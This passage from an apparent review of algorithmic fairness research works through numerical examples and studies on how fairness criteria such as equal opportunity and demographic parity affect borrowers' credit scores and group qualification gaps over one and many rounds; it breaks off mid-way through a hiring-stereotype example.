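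Liu and colleagues compare each rule with what a profit-maximizing lender would do. Such a lender, if it breaks even at 80%, would accept the top 20% of B, which raises B's average by 10.5 points. Accepting between 20% and 56% of B raises the average more, which they call relative improvement. Below 20% or above 56%, B does worse than under the profit-maximizing lender, which is relative harm. Above 82%, B's average falls, which is active harm.

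In this model, a lender interested only in profit never does active harm if every borrower it expects to profit from also gains on average. Liu and colleagues consider this condition reasonable because a bank loses the amount it lent when a borrower defaults but earns only interest when a loan is repaid. With these point values, the condition holds for any lender that loses more than twice as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan. A lender that earns 100 dollars on a repaid loan and loses only 120 on a default would profit from lending to borrowers with a 60% chance of repaying, but their credit scores would fall by 15 points on average. *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data* (Rolf, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) cites evidence that profit-maximising loans can harm borrowers.

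### Which side of the break-even point the correction reaches

An equal opportunity correction can put B's threshold above or below the borrower's break-even point, depending on what a default costs the lender. The table assumes that a repaid loan earns 100 dollars and that the lender chooses the cheapest correction.

| Cost of a default | Threshold for both groups without a correction | Effect of the correction | B's average change without it | B's average change with it |
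|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 75% | B's threshold falls to 50% | +15 | +1.5 |
| 200 | 75% | A's threshold rises to 90% | +15 | +15 |
| 400 | 90% | B's threshold falls to 75% | +10.5 | +15 |

When a default costs 120 dollars, the correction gives loans to 180 more people in B. Half of them repay and gain 75 points each. The other half default and lose 150 each, which cancels most of the group's gain. If a default took 200 points off a credit score instead of 150, the same correction would turn an average gain of 11 points into an average loss of 11.5.

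When a default costs 400 dollars, the lender starts out stricter than is best for B, and the additional people approved under the correction gain on average. But B still falls further behind because A's average rises by 26 points. With the correction, the gap between the groups widens by 11 points instead of 16.

The result also depends on the relative size of the groups. In the second row, raising A's threshold costs the lender 3,000 dollars in profit, while lowering B's would cost 9,000. If A had more than 1,200 applicants instead of 400, with the same mix of scores, lowering B's threshold would be cheaper, and B's average gain would drop from 15 points to 1.5.

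Corollaries 3.2 and 3.4 generalize this. Suppose some acceptance rate for B is higher than the profit-maximizing one but still gives B a lower true positive rate than A has under profit maximization. If B is a small enough share of the population, equal opportunity will push B's acceptance rate above that level, because overlending to a small group costs the lender less than turning away good customers in a large one (Corollary 3.4). If that level lies in the harmful part of the outcome curve, the correction does harm. If a range of such levels lies in the part with relative improvement, the correction helps at some group sizes (Corollary 3.2).

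Equal opportunity can also make the lender accept fewer people from the disadvantaged group than it would for profit alone (Corollary 3.6). This happens when a profit-seeking lender accepts a smaller share of B than of A but a larger share of B's qualified members, those who would repay, which requires large inequality within B. Suppose a default costs 400 dollars and each group has 100 applicants. In A, 70 have a 90% chance of repaying and 30 have a 70% chance. In B, 60 have a 90% chance and 40 have only a 15% chance. The lender accepts everyone with a 90% chance, which is 70% of A and 60% of B. Those accepted include 54 of B's 60 qualified members, or 90%, but only 63 of A's 84, or 75%. The cheapest correction is to refuse 10 of the 60 B applicants with a 90% chance, which lowers B's average gain from 31.5 points to about 26.

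### Comparison with demographic parity

If profit-seeking accepts a smaller share of B than of A, demographic parity never lowers B's share further. It is more likely to lend too much to B. If accepting B at the rate profit-seeking sets for A would lower B's average, demographic parity does active harm whenever B is a small enough part of the population (Corollary 3.3).

Corollary 3.5 describes a case where equal opportunity is safer. It has three conditions:

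- B's credit scores have the same distribution as A's, shifted downwards.
- The chance of repaying rises in a straight line with the credit score.
- Lending to everyone above B's own average would raise B's average.

Over a range of group sizes, then, demographic parity does active harm while equal opportunity improves B's scores. Equal opportunity also improves them at any group size where demographic parity does. This is because when fewer people in a group repay, those who do are more concentrated among its top scorers. The top half of B contains a larger share of B's qualified members than the top half of A contains of A's, so the lender can equalise true positive rates while accepting a smaller share of B than of A.

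Outside such conditions, neither criterion is always better. Liu and colleagues also found cases where demographic parity helps the group and equal opportunity harms it. A lender needs the full distribution of scores in both groups to know which case it faces.

The model also keeps the quality of the lender's score fixed. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) summarises a 2022 result that requiring "impact parity" can leave everyone worse off, including the protected group, because it gives firms less incentive to invest in accuracy. Hardt and colleagues expected equal opportunity to give a lender with a poor score more incentive to do so.

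### The experiment with American credit scores

Liu and colleagues tested the criteria on the 2003 credit scores that Hardt and colleagues had used. They compared Black and white non-Hispanic people, with population shares of 18% and 82%, and used the data to estimate each group's chance of repaying at each score.

In one version, a default cost the lender four times what it earned on a repaid loan, so a loan broke even at an 80% chance of repayment. Under demographic parity, the lender lent so much to the Black group that the group's average credit score fell. Equal opportunity came much closer to the best lending rate for the group, but changed its average score by about as much as pure profit-seeking did. In the other version, a default cost ten times what a repaid loan earned, so the break-even point was about 91%. None of the rules did active harm in that version, and Liu and colleagues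 suggest that fairness criteria may do more for the minority group when the lender is this strict.

The data contain real credit scores and repayment records, but the 75 and 150 points are assumptions, and nobody in the data received a loan because of a correction. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the ranking of the criteria depends on the lender's costs, but only weak evidence about what would happen to actual borrowers. It also covers only one round. Using the same credit scores, *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making* (2019) found that early active harm does not necessarily determine where a group ends up.

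### If the lender underrates the group

Liu and colleagues also relax the assumption of perfect data by considering a lender that systematically underestimates B's credit scores. Proposition 4.1 shows that this lender accepts too few people from B, whether it pursues profit alone or also enforces demographic parity. The same holds under equal opportunity if the errors also make B's true positive rate look too low.

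Underestimating B's chance of repaying strengthens the case for a correction. With accurate scores and a default cost of $120, the invented lender accepts 44% of B applicants, and any change to that rate makes B worse off. If the lender underestimated every B applicant's chance of repaying by 25 percentage points, it would still rank them correctly but would accept only 20%. Raising that rate to anything below 56% would help B. If past screening had instead inflated B's scores, as in bias reversal, the lender would already tend to lend B too much.

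### What a refusal costs

The finding that more lending can hurt a group depends on the assumption that refusals do no damage. Liu and colleagues note that a refused credit application may lower a credit score, but consider the effect small compared with that of a default. Valdrighi and colleagues make the same assumption in the credit simulation they used to test SELLF. The assumption may not hold, because a refused applicant may apply to several other lenders, and each formal check of the applicant's credit file can lower the score further (*FairSense*, 2025).

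The next table repeats the calculation for B with a loss of 50 points for every refusal. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) uses this figure in most of its experiments.

| Lowest chance of repaying that the lender accepts | Average change in B if a refusal costs nothing | Average change in B if a refusal costs 50 points |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | +10.5 | −29.5 |
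| 75% | +15 | −13 |
| 50% | +1.5 | −8.5 |
| 30% | −15 | −15 |

The correction that lowers B's threshold from 75% to 50% was harmful when a refusal didn't lower a person's score, but now it leaves B better off than no correction would. The correction starts to help once a refusal lowers the score by more than 37.5 points, because people with an even chance of repaying lose 37.5 points on average when they get a loan.

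To account for the effect of refusal, Liu and colleagues replace the expected change from acceptance with the difference between the expected changes from acceptance and refusal. Their results still hold if a profit-seeking lender would not lower the group's average. That condition fails in the last column, where even the profit-seeking threshold of 75% lowers the average by 13 points.

None of these papers measures what a refusal does to real applicants. A loss of 37.5 points from one refusal would be hard to reconcile with Liu and colleagues' view that the effect is small. But a credit score also leaves out other effects of refusal, such as a house a family did not buy or a business it did not start. In other settings, refusal is clearly more dangerous than acceptance. Valdrighi and colleagues give the example of a medical treatment that does no harm when it fails, while untreated patients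 get worse, so every additional acceptance helps the patient.

### Aiming for the group's improvement directly

If a lender can predict how loans affect credit scores, it does not need a fairness criterion to help B. Liu and colleagues propose that the lender choose the rule that raises B's average the most without giving up more than a fixed amount of profit. Proposition 4.2 shows that the best such rule is a threshold. The lender accepts more of B until it reaches the peak of the outcome curve or has given up the full amount of profit allowed.

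When a default costs 400 dollars, lowering B's threshold from 90% to 75% costs the lender 3,000 dollars. With a budget of 1,500 dollars, the lender could accept half of the people with a 75% chance of repaying, and B's average gain would be 12.75 points. With a budget of 10,000 dollars, it would still spend only 3,000, because further loans would lower B's average.

This approach gives up equal treatment of equally qualified people. When a default costs 120 dollars, keeping the threshold at 75% is best for B's average, but it denies loans to 40% of B's qualified members, compared with 10% of A's. Those refused in B include 90 people who would have repaid, whom the lender turns down to spare 90 others a default. An average also doesn't show how gains and losses are distributed among individuals, which Liu and colleagues leave to future work.

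Rolf and colleagues extend the idea to decision-makers who can only estimate both profit and welfare. Their rule accepts a person if:

(1 − α) × estimated profit + α × estimated gain in welfare ≥ 0

The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of welfare. At a default cost of 400 dollars, lending to someone with a 75% chance of repaying costs the lender 25 dollars on average and gains the borrower 18.75 points, so the lender accepts them if it values each point at 1.33 dollars or more. It never accepts someone with a 50% chance, because both the lender and the borrower lose on average. A rule based on mistaken estimates does worse than the ideal rule by at most the average size of the errors in the two estimates, weighted by 1 − α and α.

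### Guarantees without a model of the effects

A lender may not know how its decisions affect people. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) introduces ELF, an algorithm that learns these effects from past cases. It needs a record of some later outcome, such as each applicant's savings rate two years after the decision.

1. Split the records in two, and use the first part to train a new classifier.
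2. Use the second part to estimate each group's later outcome under the new classifier. Each person's recorded outcome gets a weight equal to the probability that the new classifier would make the recorded decision, divided by the probability that the old one made it.
3. Calculate how bad the result could be, given the amount of data. Return the classifier only if it passes, and otherwise report that there is no solution.

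If the old classifier gave an applicant a 50% chance of a loan, the new one gives 75%, and the applicant got the loan, their savings are weighted by 1.5. The user sets a standard, for example that B's average savings must not fall below their level under the old classifier, and a tolerance, such as 10%. ELF then has at most a 10% chance of returning a classifier that violates the standard.

Like the reweighting of incomplete records, the guarantee requires that the old classifier had some chance of making every decision the new one might make. The world must also stay the same from when the data are collected to when the new classifier is used. Weber and colleagues concede that this is a strong assumption when each outcome takes years to observe.

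A test of ELF used data on young people leaving foster care in the United States to train classifiers that predict who will find a full-time job. The standard required that neither Black nor white youth do worse than under the old classifier. Over 500 trials, ELF never returned a classifier that violated this standard. Classifiers trained under equal opportunity and four other common criteria failed it for Black youth every time. With 1,000 records, ELF was 83% accurate and the others were over 90%, but the difference shrank with more data.

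The comparison is weaker evidence against equal opportunity than it looks. The later outcomes were synthetic, generated by a formula in which a favourable prediction helped qualified and unqualified people equally. To meet the standard, a classifier essentially had to give favourable predictions to at least as large a share of each race as the old one did, which equal opportunity does not aim to do. The experiment confirms that ELF works as promised, but shows little about how often equal opportunity harms people in practice.

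### When a fairer rule later pays for itself

Valdrighi and colleagues ask whether the lender's losses from a fairer rule persist after its decisions have changed the applicants. They use the framework of performative prediction, the study of predictions that change the population they describe. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, shows that Liu and colleagues' model also fits this framework, and cites a finding that a model can be fair when trained but become unfair after deployment.

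The lender chooses its thresholds by minimising (1 − λ) × its loss + λ × unfairness, where λ is a weight from 0 to 1. People's credit scores change after the first round, and the lender applies the same thresholds to the new scores. Valdrighi and colleagues call a weight dominated if, in the second round, a larger weight does at least as well on both the lender's loss and fairness, and better on at least one.

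The egalitarian measure of unfairness is the gap between the groups. When it counts only refusals of qualified people, it is a variant of equal opportunity. The Rawlsian measure is the loss of the worse-off group, so a lender can reduce it only by treating that group better, not by refusing more people in the other group.

Theorem 5.2 supposes that accepting disadvantaged applicants at the lender's break-even point leaves them, on average, less costly to the lender in the next round than refusing them would. Under the Rawlsian measure, every weight below some positive level, including zero, is then dominated. If unfairness counts only refusals of qualified people, the result also requires that a refusal lower credit scores no more than a default does. Under the egalitarian measure, the lender must also gain more on the disadvantaged group than it loses on the advantaged one, and the disadvantaged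 group must not overtake the advantaged one.

Suppose a lender earns 100 dollars on a repaid loan and loses 400 on a default, so it expects to break even on a borrower with an 80% chance of repaying. If repaying raises the borrower's chance of repaying the next loan to 85%, the lender expects to earn 25 dollars on that loan. A borrower who defaults gets no second loan, so the lender loses nothing more. Accepting the borrower the first time is therefore worth 0.8 × 25 = 20 dollars in the second round, while refusing the borrower is worth nothing.

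Valdrighi and colleagues simulated 500,000 applicants based on the same American credit scores. They lowered an applicant's score by 150 points for a default and 50 for a refusal, and varied the gain for repaying.

| Gain from repaying, in points | Weights below this are dominated | Threshold for Black applicants at that weight |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | 0.09 | About 620 |
| 75 | 0.19 | About 580 |
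| 150 | 0.27 | About 550 |

The most profitable threshold for Black applicants in the first round was about 655. These results use the Rawlsian measure, and the threshold for white applicants did not change. Under the egalitarian measure, the lender also raised the threshold for white applicants, who made up 88% of the population. It lost more on them than it gained on Black applicants, and its second-round loss was lowest when it gave fairness no weight.

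The favorable result therefore applies mainly to a rule that only adds acceptances, whereas an equal opportunity correction may also remove some from the advantaged group. The experiments also counted all refusals, which makes the egalitarian version demographic parity, so they do not test equal opportunity. The comparison also omits the lender's first-round losses. These are close to zero for loans just below the break-even point, but a lender that lowered its threshold from 655 to 550 would lose money on many first loans.

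A lender's loss can fall without applicants becoming better off. In one simulation, credit scores could only fall, and only after a default. A lender judged by its accuracy did better in the second round after lending more to Black applicants, because many of them defaulted and it could then correctly refuse them. A lender judged by its profits on the loans it made showed no such improvement.

Counting only refusals of qualified people can mislead in a similar way. If a refusal lowers credit scores more than a default does, a stricter threshold can reduce the number of qualified people the lender refuses in the next round, because some of those it refused in the first round are no longer qualified.

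## Whether the gap between groups closes over many rounds

A lender that corrects its model once will have to correct it again for the next applicants, some of whom will have been changed by its earlier decisions. The outcome curve covers only one round. Where two groups end up after many rounds depends on how quickly their members gain and lose qualifications.

### The update rule

Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?*, model how each group's qualification rate changes from round to round using two probabilities. An unqualified member becomes qualified by the next round with probability g0, and a qualified member stays qualified with probability g1.

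Next qualification rate = g0 × unqualified share + g1 × qualified share

Both numbers depend on the lender, because a loan or a refusal changes a person's prospects. In an invented example, an unqualified person has a 40% chance of being qualified in the next round after getting a loan and a 10% chance after a refusal. A qualified person stays qualified with a 90% chance after a loan and a 70% chance after a refusal. If the lender accepts 80% of qualified people and 20% of unqualified people, then:

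g0 = 0.2 × 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.16

g1 = 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.86

The lender keeps these acceptance rates in both groups, so it satisfies equalized odds in every round. At the start, 75% of A and 45% of B are qualified.

| Round | A | B, with the same chances as A | B, with lower chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 75% | 45% | 45% |
| 1 | 68.5% | 47.5% | 41.5% |
| 2 | 64.0% | 49.3% | 39.1% |
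| 5 | 57.0% | 51.9% | 35.3% |
| Long run | 53.3% | 53.3% | 33.3% |

If B's members have the same chances as A's, the gap shrinks by 30% a round, from 30 points to about 5 after five rounds. The share of the gap that carries over from one round to the next is g1 − g0, here 0.70. Both groups settle at 53%, the rate at which as many people gain qualifications as lose them:

Long-run rate = g0 / (g0 + 1 − g1)

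The gap closes more because A falls from 75% than because B rises. Equal treatment still helps B. If the lender had kept accepting only 60% of B's qualified members and 10% of its unqualified ones, B would have settled at 42%.

In the last column, B has a g0 of 0.10 and a g1 of 0.80, perhaps because its members have smaller savings to fall back on. The inherited gap fades as fast as before, since 70% of it again carries over each round. But B settles at 33%, 20 points behind A, although the lender treats equally qualified people in the two groups alike in every round.

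Fixed acceptance rates are a simplification. In Zhang and colleagues' full model, the lender chooses the most profitable thresholds each round, and these thresholds fall or stay the same as qualification rates rise. A fairness criterion also links the two groups' thresholds, so a change in A's qualification rate can change B's threshold.

### What acceptance does to people

The example assumes that getting a loan makes people more likely to be qualified in the next round, which Zhang and colleagues call the "leg-up" effect. They call the opposite effect "lack of motivation": accepted people may make less effort, which leaves them less likely to be qualified in the next round than if they had been refused, whether or not they are qualified now. The two effects can operate together, but most of the theorems cover cases where the same effect dominates among both qualified and unqualified people.

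An equilibrium is a pair of qualification rates that, once reached, stays the same. At least one exists if thresholds respond smoothly to the rates and none of the chances is 0 or 1 (Theorem 1). Theorem 2 gives conditions for there to be only one, which hold, for example, if acceptance and refusal leave people with similar enough chances.

The groups may never reach an equilibrium. When acceptance reduces motivation, a high qualification rate leads the decision-maker to accept more people, which lowers the rate. The decision-maker then becomes stricter, and the rate rises again. Zhang and colleagues simulated this with American data on reoffending, without a fairness criterion. When lack of motivation dominated, the rates swung back and forth indefinitely in 29% of the 125 sets of probabilities they tried.

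### When equal opportunity narrows, widens or creates a gap

Theorems 3 to 5 assume a single equilibrium and compare equal opportunity with a policy in which the lender sets the most profitable threshold for each group. The threshold applies to something the lender observes, such as a credit score, not to the probability of repayment.

Theorem 4 covers groups that differ only in their members' chances of gaining or keeping qualifications. Qualified people have the same distribution of credit scores in both groups, and so do unqualified people. If a smaller share of B's members is qualified, a person with a given score is less likely to be qualified in B than in A, so a lender that cares only about profit sets a higher cut-off for B. Equal opportunity requires a common cut-off, which lies between the two, so the lender accepts more of B and fewer of A. If the leg-up effect dominates, this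 cannot widen the gap and usually narrows it. If lack of motivation dominates, it cannot narrow the gap and usually widens it. B stays behind either way, because a common cut-off doesn't remove its members' disadvantage in gaining or keeping qualifications.

Theorem 5 applies when both groups have the same chances of being qualified in the next round and acceptance raises those chances. Qualified people also have the same credit scores in both groups, but B's unqualified members tend to have lower scores than A's. Equal opportunity then always narrows the gap, provided a good loan earns enough relative to the cost of a bad one. B again stays behind, because the common cut-off accepts a smaller share of its unqualified members, and in this model those mistaken acceptances help people become qualified. If the lender in the example accepted 20% of A's unqualified members but only 10% of B's,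 B would settle at 48% qualified and A at 53%.

Equal opportunity can also create a gap. Theorem 3 concerns two groups that would reach equal qualification rates under a lender interested only in profit, even though equally qualified people have different credit scores depending on their group. Imposing either equal opportunity or demographic parity then makes the rates unequal. For example, suppose the lender accepts 60% of B's qualified members and 80% of A's, but a qualified person who is refused has an 80% chance of staying qualified in B and a 70% chance in A. If everything else is the same, the qualification rate settles at 53% in both groups. If the lender instead accepts 70% of qualified members in each group, it must also accept 15% of A's unqualified members and 25% of B's. The qualification rate then settles at 48% in A and 57% in B. The rates were equal only because the difference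 in acceptance rates happened to offset the difference in how often refused people stayed qualified, and the correction removed the first difference. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such coincidences are uncommon.

They also simulated nine randomly generated pairs of groups for each of three situations.

| What differs between the groups | Effect of acceptance | Gap under equal opportunity | Gap under demographic parity |
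|---|---|---|---|
| Chances of gaining or keeping qualifications | Leg-up | 1% to 21% narrower | 2% to 41% narrower |
| Chances of gaining or keeping qualifications | Lack of motivation | 4% to 14% wider | 10% to 52% wider |
| Credit scores of unqualified people | Leg-up | 10% to 70% narrower | Less than 0.2 points |

The theorems give only the direction of the change, and the simulations suggest that the change is often small. In one pair with unequal chances, equal opportunity reduced a gap of 58.8 points to 57.6. It reduced the gap more where the groups differed in their credit scores. Demographic parity reduced it further still, though in five of the nine pairs it put the group that had been behind very slightly ahead.

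### A simulation that starts from real credit scores

Zhang and colleagues then applied the model to the American credit scores that Hardt and colleagues had used. At the start, 34% of Black and 76% of white borrowers were qualified. They assumed that acceptance helps borrowers, and tried 25 combinations of chances, using the same combination for both groups each time.

Black borrowers stayed behind throughout, although demographic parity generally brought the groups close to equality. Under equal opportunity, the groups could reach equality if qualified people whom the lender refused were likely to stay qualified. If they were unlikely to, equal opportunity made inequality worse as loans became more helpful to unqualified people. This doesn't contradict Theorem 5, which assumes that qualified people have the same credit scores in both groups. The gap grew when Zhang and colleagues gave Black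 borrowers lower chances than white borrowers.

Only the simulation's starting point comes from data. The chances of gaining and keeping qualifications are assumptions, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such chances are extremely hard to measure and that small changes in them can reverse a conclusion. The simulation therefore can't forecast the gap between groups of real borrowers.

### Identical groups that stay apart

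In the update rule with equal chances, an inherited gap fades because an unqualified person's prospects do not depend on how many others in the group are qualified. *Unintended Selection* (Raab and Liu, 2021) drops this assumption. In its model, people copy only members of their own group who seem to be doing well. The groups differ only in their starting qualification rates.

Let W1 be the average success of qualified people and W0 that of unqualified people, where success depends partly on whether the lender accepts them. W1 and W0 are the same in both groups, because the lender uses one threshold and equally qualified people have the same distribution of credit scores. The number of qualified people for each unqualified one then changes as follows:

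Next ratio = current ratio × W1 / W0

If 80% of group A and 40% of group B are qualified, the ratio of qualified to unqualified people is 4 in A and two thirds in B. Each round multiplies both ratios by the same amount, so A's stays six times B's. The ratios stop changing when qualified and unqualified people do equally well. If the groups are the same size and this happens when half the population is qualified, 71% of A and 29% of B end up qualified. The gap grows from 40 points to 42, even though the lender satisfies equalized odds, and therefore equal opportunity, in every round.

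In Raab and Liu's simulations of several remedies, a lender following demographic parity accepted many people from the less qualified group, but few of them became qualified. The groups converged when the lender chose the most profitable threshold for each, although this violates both demographic parity and equalized odds. Small adjustments to the common threshold also closed the gap. Their formula requires the lender to be slightly stricter with the group that is behind and slightly more lenient with the other. At the stable equilibrium, a stricter threshold makes it more worthwhile to be qualified, because a lenient lender accepts many people who are not. The lender could also lower both thresholds at the same time so that nobody loses a loan.

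The result depends on the groups being completely isolated from each other. Raab and Liu call this their most tenuous assumption and expect that even fairly weak contact would eventually close the gap.

Mouzannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2018), in *From Fair Decision Making To Social Equality*, describe another way for a gap between similar groups to persist. Both groups respond to the lender in the same way, but the response depends on how many of a group's members the lender accepts, so a group's qualification rate can settle at one of several levels. For example, if any group above 50% moves towards 80% and any group below 50% moves towards 20%, and A starts at 75% and B at 45%, the gap grows from 30 points towards 60. The lender in this model identifies qualified people perfectly and accepts all of them, so the true positive rate is 100% in both groups throughout.

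Their paper is mainly about demographic parity, which the lender can satisfy by refusing some of A's qualified members or accepting some of B's unqualified ones. If a repaid loan earns 100 dollars and a default costs 120, refusing A's members is cheaper unless A makes up more than about 55% of applicants. If 75% of A's members and 45% of B's are qualified, a lender that chooses this option would refuse 40% of A's qualified members.

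Refusals are almost guaranteed to make the groups equal if qualified people are never less likely than unqualified people to be qualified in the next round. But they do so by lowering A to B's level, which is 20% in this example. Extra acceptances may or may not raise B to A's level, in which case both groups end at 80%. Mouzannar and colleagues found that extra acceptances can also prevent groups from becoming equal when they would have done so without any fairness criterion.

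### When people weigh up whether to become qualified

Rejection may discourage a group from investing in skills, and the decision-maker may then pay less attention to that group. Liu, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally*, model this process. A person trains for a job only if:

value of the job × (true positive rate − false positive rate) > cost of training

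The rates are those of the person's own group. If the employer often overlooks qualified people in group B or hires unqualified ones, B's members have less reason to train.

Suppose the job is worth 0.8 and the cost of training is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so 80% of people would train for an employer that judged everyone correctly. Groups A and B are the same size but show their ability in different ways. For example, people who write references may praise men and women for different qualities. A rule that is perfect for A accepts only 75% of B's qualified members and 25% of its unqualified members. Training therefore raises a B member's chance of being accepted by 50 percentage points, which makes it worth 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4, so 40% of B trains, compared with 80% of A. A rule halfway between the groups' ideal rules has error rates of 12.5% in both groups, and 60% of each group trains.

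If a good hire earns the employer more than a bad one costs, the halfway outcome is unstable. Once slightly more people are qualified in A than in B, the employer does best with A's ideal rule, and B falls to 40%. If B had been slightly ahead, A would have fallen instead. When a bad hire costs more than a good one earns, the employer prefers the less qualified group's ideal rule. That group then trains more and overtakes the other, so the employer keeps switching between the two rules.

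Liu and colleagues do not analyse an equal opportunity requirement, but their equations imply that it would help B here. The halfway rule is the best single rule with equal true positive rates, whatever the qualification rates are, so the employer would keep using it and both groups would settle at 60%. Using a separate rule for each group would also satisfy equal opportunity, and 80% of each group would train. This advantage depends on each group having a perfect rule. Otherwise, separate rules can keep the qualification rate low in a group that starts with few qualified members, because the most profitable rule for that group may give its members less reason to train than a shared rule would.

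### Gaps that start by chance

Pokharel, Sen and colleagues (2026, first posted October 2025) examine whether groups that start out equal stay equal in *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies*. They divide two groups of the same size into "high" and "low" types, roughly people with good and poor prospects. A college with places for a fraction of each generation admits high types first. It gives people of the same type the same chance in both groups, which satisfies equalized odds. People it admits are likely to be high types in the next generation, while people it rejects are much less likely to be, and rejected low types stay low.

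If college has places for 30% of the population and 90% of those admitted succeed, a group that starts with 10% high types and one that starts with 70% both settle at 27%. Near 27%, the equations imply that the gap between groups shrinks by about 14% per generation, so it takes almost five generations to halve. It takes longer if college is more effective, because the advantage of having attended lasts longer.

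New gaps also keep appearing by chance, especially in small groups. In simulations with about 100 people in each group and places for 10% of the population, the largest gap over 100 generations averaged about 10 percentage points, even though only 9% of people would be high types on average. These gaps open and close without favouring either group in the long run.

A small advantage for whichever group is ahead makes the gap permanent. Pokharel and colleagues add 3 percentage points to the chance that a person who does not attend college becomes or remains a high type, but only in the leading group, whose members might, for example, hear about jobs from successful friends. With college places for 30%, the equations settle at about 35% in the leading group and 20% in the other. If the advantage is 15 points or more, the trailing group ends up with no high types and no college places.

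The researchers also ran a more realistic simulation, with 500 people in each group and ability measured on a continuous scale. Both groups started with the same distribution of ability, which had a standard deviation of 1. Without an advantage for the leading group, each took about half the college places in the long run. When people in the leading group who did not attend college gained an average of 0.06 in ability per generation, that group took about 60% of the places. When the average gain was 0.24 or more, it often took over 70%. Adding college places reduced the imbalance but did not remove it.

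### Making the long-run gap itself the target

Equal error rates do not guarantee that a gap closes, so some researchers train algorithms to reduce the long-run gap directly. In *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies*, Lear and Zhang (2025) measure how much each group's qualifications improve over the series of decisions and divide the difference in improvement between the groups into three parts.

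Suppose the average credit score rises by 30 points in A and 10 in B, a difference of 20. If the bank had refused everybody, the average would have risen by 8 points in A and 2 in B, so 6 points of the difference come from the environment. To divide the other 14, Lear and Zhang imagine people whose credit scores develop as they do under the bank's actual decisions, but at every step they count only what each person would have gained from a refusal. If A's average gain counted this way is 5 points more than B's, the delayed effect of earlier loans is 5 − 6 = −1 point, which means those loans slightly reduced A's later advantage by changing people's credit scores. The remaining 15 points are the direct effect of each loan on the borrower's credit score.

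Lear and Zhang compared their algorithms with others, including one that penalised violations of equal opportunity, in three simulated lending markets, using repayment probabilities learned from two sets of real loan data. Their algorithms left a smaller difference in qualification gains in all three markets, as expected, since only they were designed to reduce it. Training reduced the direct effect more than the delayed one. No lending rule can change the part of the difference that comes from the environment, because it is defined by what would happen if the bank lent to nobody.

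In *Simulating Eutopia* (July 2026), Palit, Das and colleagues compared targets in a lending simulation with 12,000 men and 12,000 women, based on American census data. The simulated people apply more often if their group is wealthier or has recently received more loans. The researchers trained each lending algorithm for 1,000 episodes of 200 decision steps, then used it for another 3,000, and repeated everything ten times. The table gives the averages for an algorithm that accounts for how applicants respond to its decisions.

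| What the lender aims for | Final gap in average wealth | Men's gain in wealth divided by women's | Profit, in millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 1,181 | 4.7 | 7.5 |
| Profit and equal true positive rates | 1,087 | 4.0 | 7.4 |
| Profit and equal average wealth | 47 | 1.05 | 4.9 |

Equal opportunity made almost no difference to the wealth gap, and the 94-point improvement is well within the variation between runs. The lender met the criterion early and then behaved much like one interested only in profit. Men started out wealthier, applied four times as often and received four times as many loans per person. The share of women who received a loan in a given episode peaked at 5% to 7% and later fell to 1.8%. The true positive rates stayed equal because they exclude people who have stopped applying.

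However, Palit and colleagues measure wealth, not qualification rates. Each person's risk of default stays fixed, so the simulation can't show whether a gap in qualifications would close. Borrowers also lose nothing when they default, so overlending can't harm them in the way the outcome curve describes. This favours a lender that tries to equalise wealth by making more loans.

### Which assumptions drive the disagreements

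For groups whose members have the same prospects, the models differ mainly in how much of a gap carries over from one round to the next. With fixed acceptance rates, 70% carries over in the worked example of the update rule, and about 86% carries over in the college model near its equilibrium, so the gap closes in both. In Raab and Liu's model, the whole gap carries over once the population has settled. Where there are several stable rates, the gap can grow. Equal error rates are less likely to close an old gap when a person's prospects depend more on the success of others in the same group.

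When groups differ in their chances of becoming or staying qualified, a gap remains even if none of the old one carries over. Zhang and colleagues allow for such differences, while Raab and Liu exclude them to show that a gap can last without them. The distinction matters to the lender because contact between the groups may eventually close the gap if B is behind only because of where it started, but the gap will keep coming back if B's members still have a harder time becoming or staying qualified.

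The models also differ on whether leniency helps. Accepting more of B raises its qualification rate in the leg-up case, but lowers it at Raab and Liu's stable equilibrium because people have less reason to become qualified. There is little evidence on this point. To support the leg-up assumption in lending, Zhang and colleagues cite research on group loans in Burkina Faso, which found that effective training and leadership among borrowers can improve repayment. That research does not show that a loan alone has the same effect.

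None of these studies followed real applicants through repeated rounds of corrected decisions. The closest they come is a comparison that Mouzannar and colleagues use to show how slowly populations change. In 1967, 13% of American men aged 25 and over had a bachelor's degree, compared with 8% of women. By 2015, the figures were 32% and 33%. Reported reasons include a 1972 civil rights law against sex discrimination in education and the removal of quotas that had limited women's admission. The gap took almost half a century to close, and the figures can't separate the effect of fairer admissions from everything else that changed for women in that time.

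## Temporary preferences and help outside the classifier

If equal treatment closes an old gap slowly or not at all, a decision-maker could favour the disadvantaged group temporarily, hoping to narrow the gap until the preference is no longer needed. Alternatively, a lender, employer or government could change what happens to people before and after the decision.

### How a preference can end a negative belief or confirm it

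Supporters of hiring preferences expect employers to think better of a group after seeing more of its members at work. Critics expect employers to lower their standards, see worse work and think less of the group. *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (Coate and Loury, 1993) shows that either can happen even if the groups have the same abilities and the same costs of training.

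In their model, an employer cannot see who has trained, and has only a test result and a belief about how many people in each group are qualified. The following numbers are invented for the simplest version of the model. Group B makes up 5% of the workforce. Workers' training costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a promotion is worth 0.8 to a worker. Half of qualified workers pass the test, and the other half get an unclear result. Three quarters of unqualified workers fail, and the rest get an unclear result. Promoting a qualified worker earns the employer 10,000 dollars, and promoting an unqualified one costs 14,000.

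1. The employer believes that 60% of A is qualified. Three quarters of A's members with unclear results are then qualified, so the employer promotes them as well as those who pass. Training raises an A member's chance of promotion from 25% to 100%, which is worth 0.8 × 0.75, or 0.6. So 60% of A trains.
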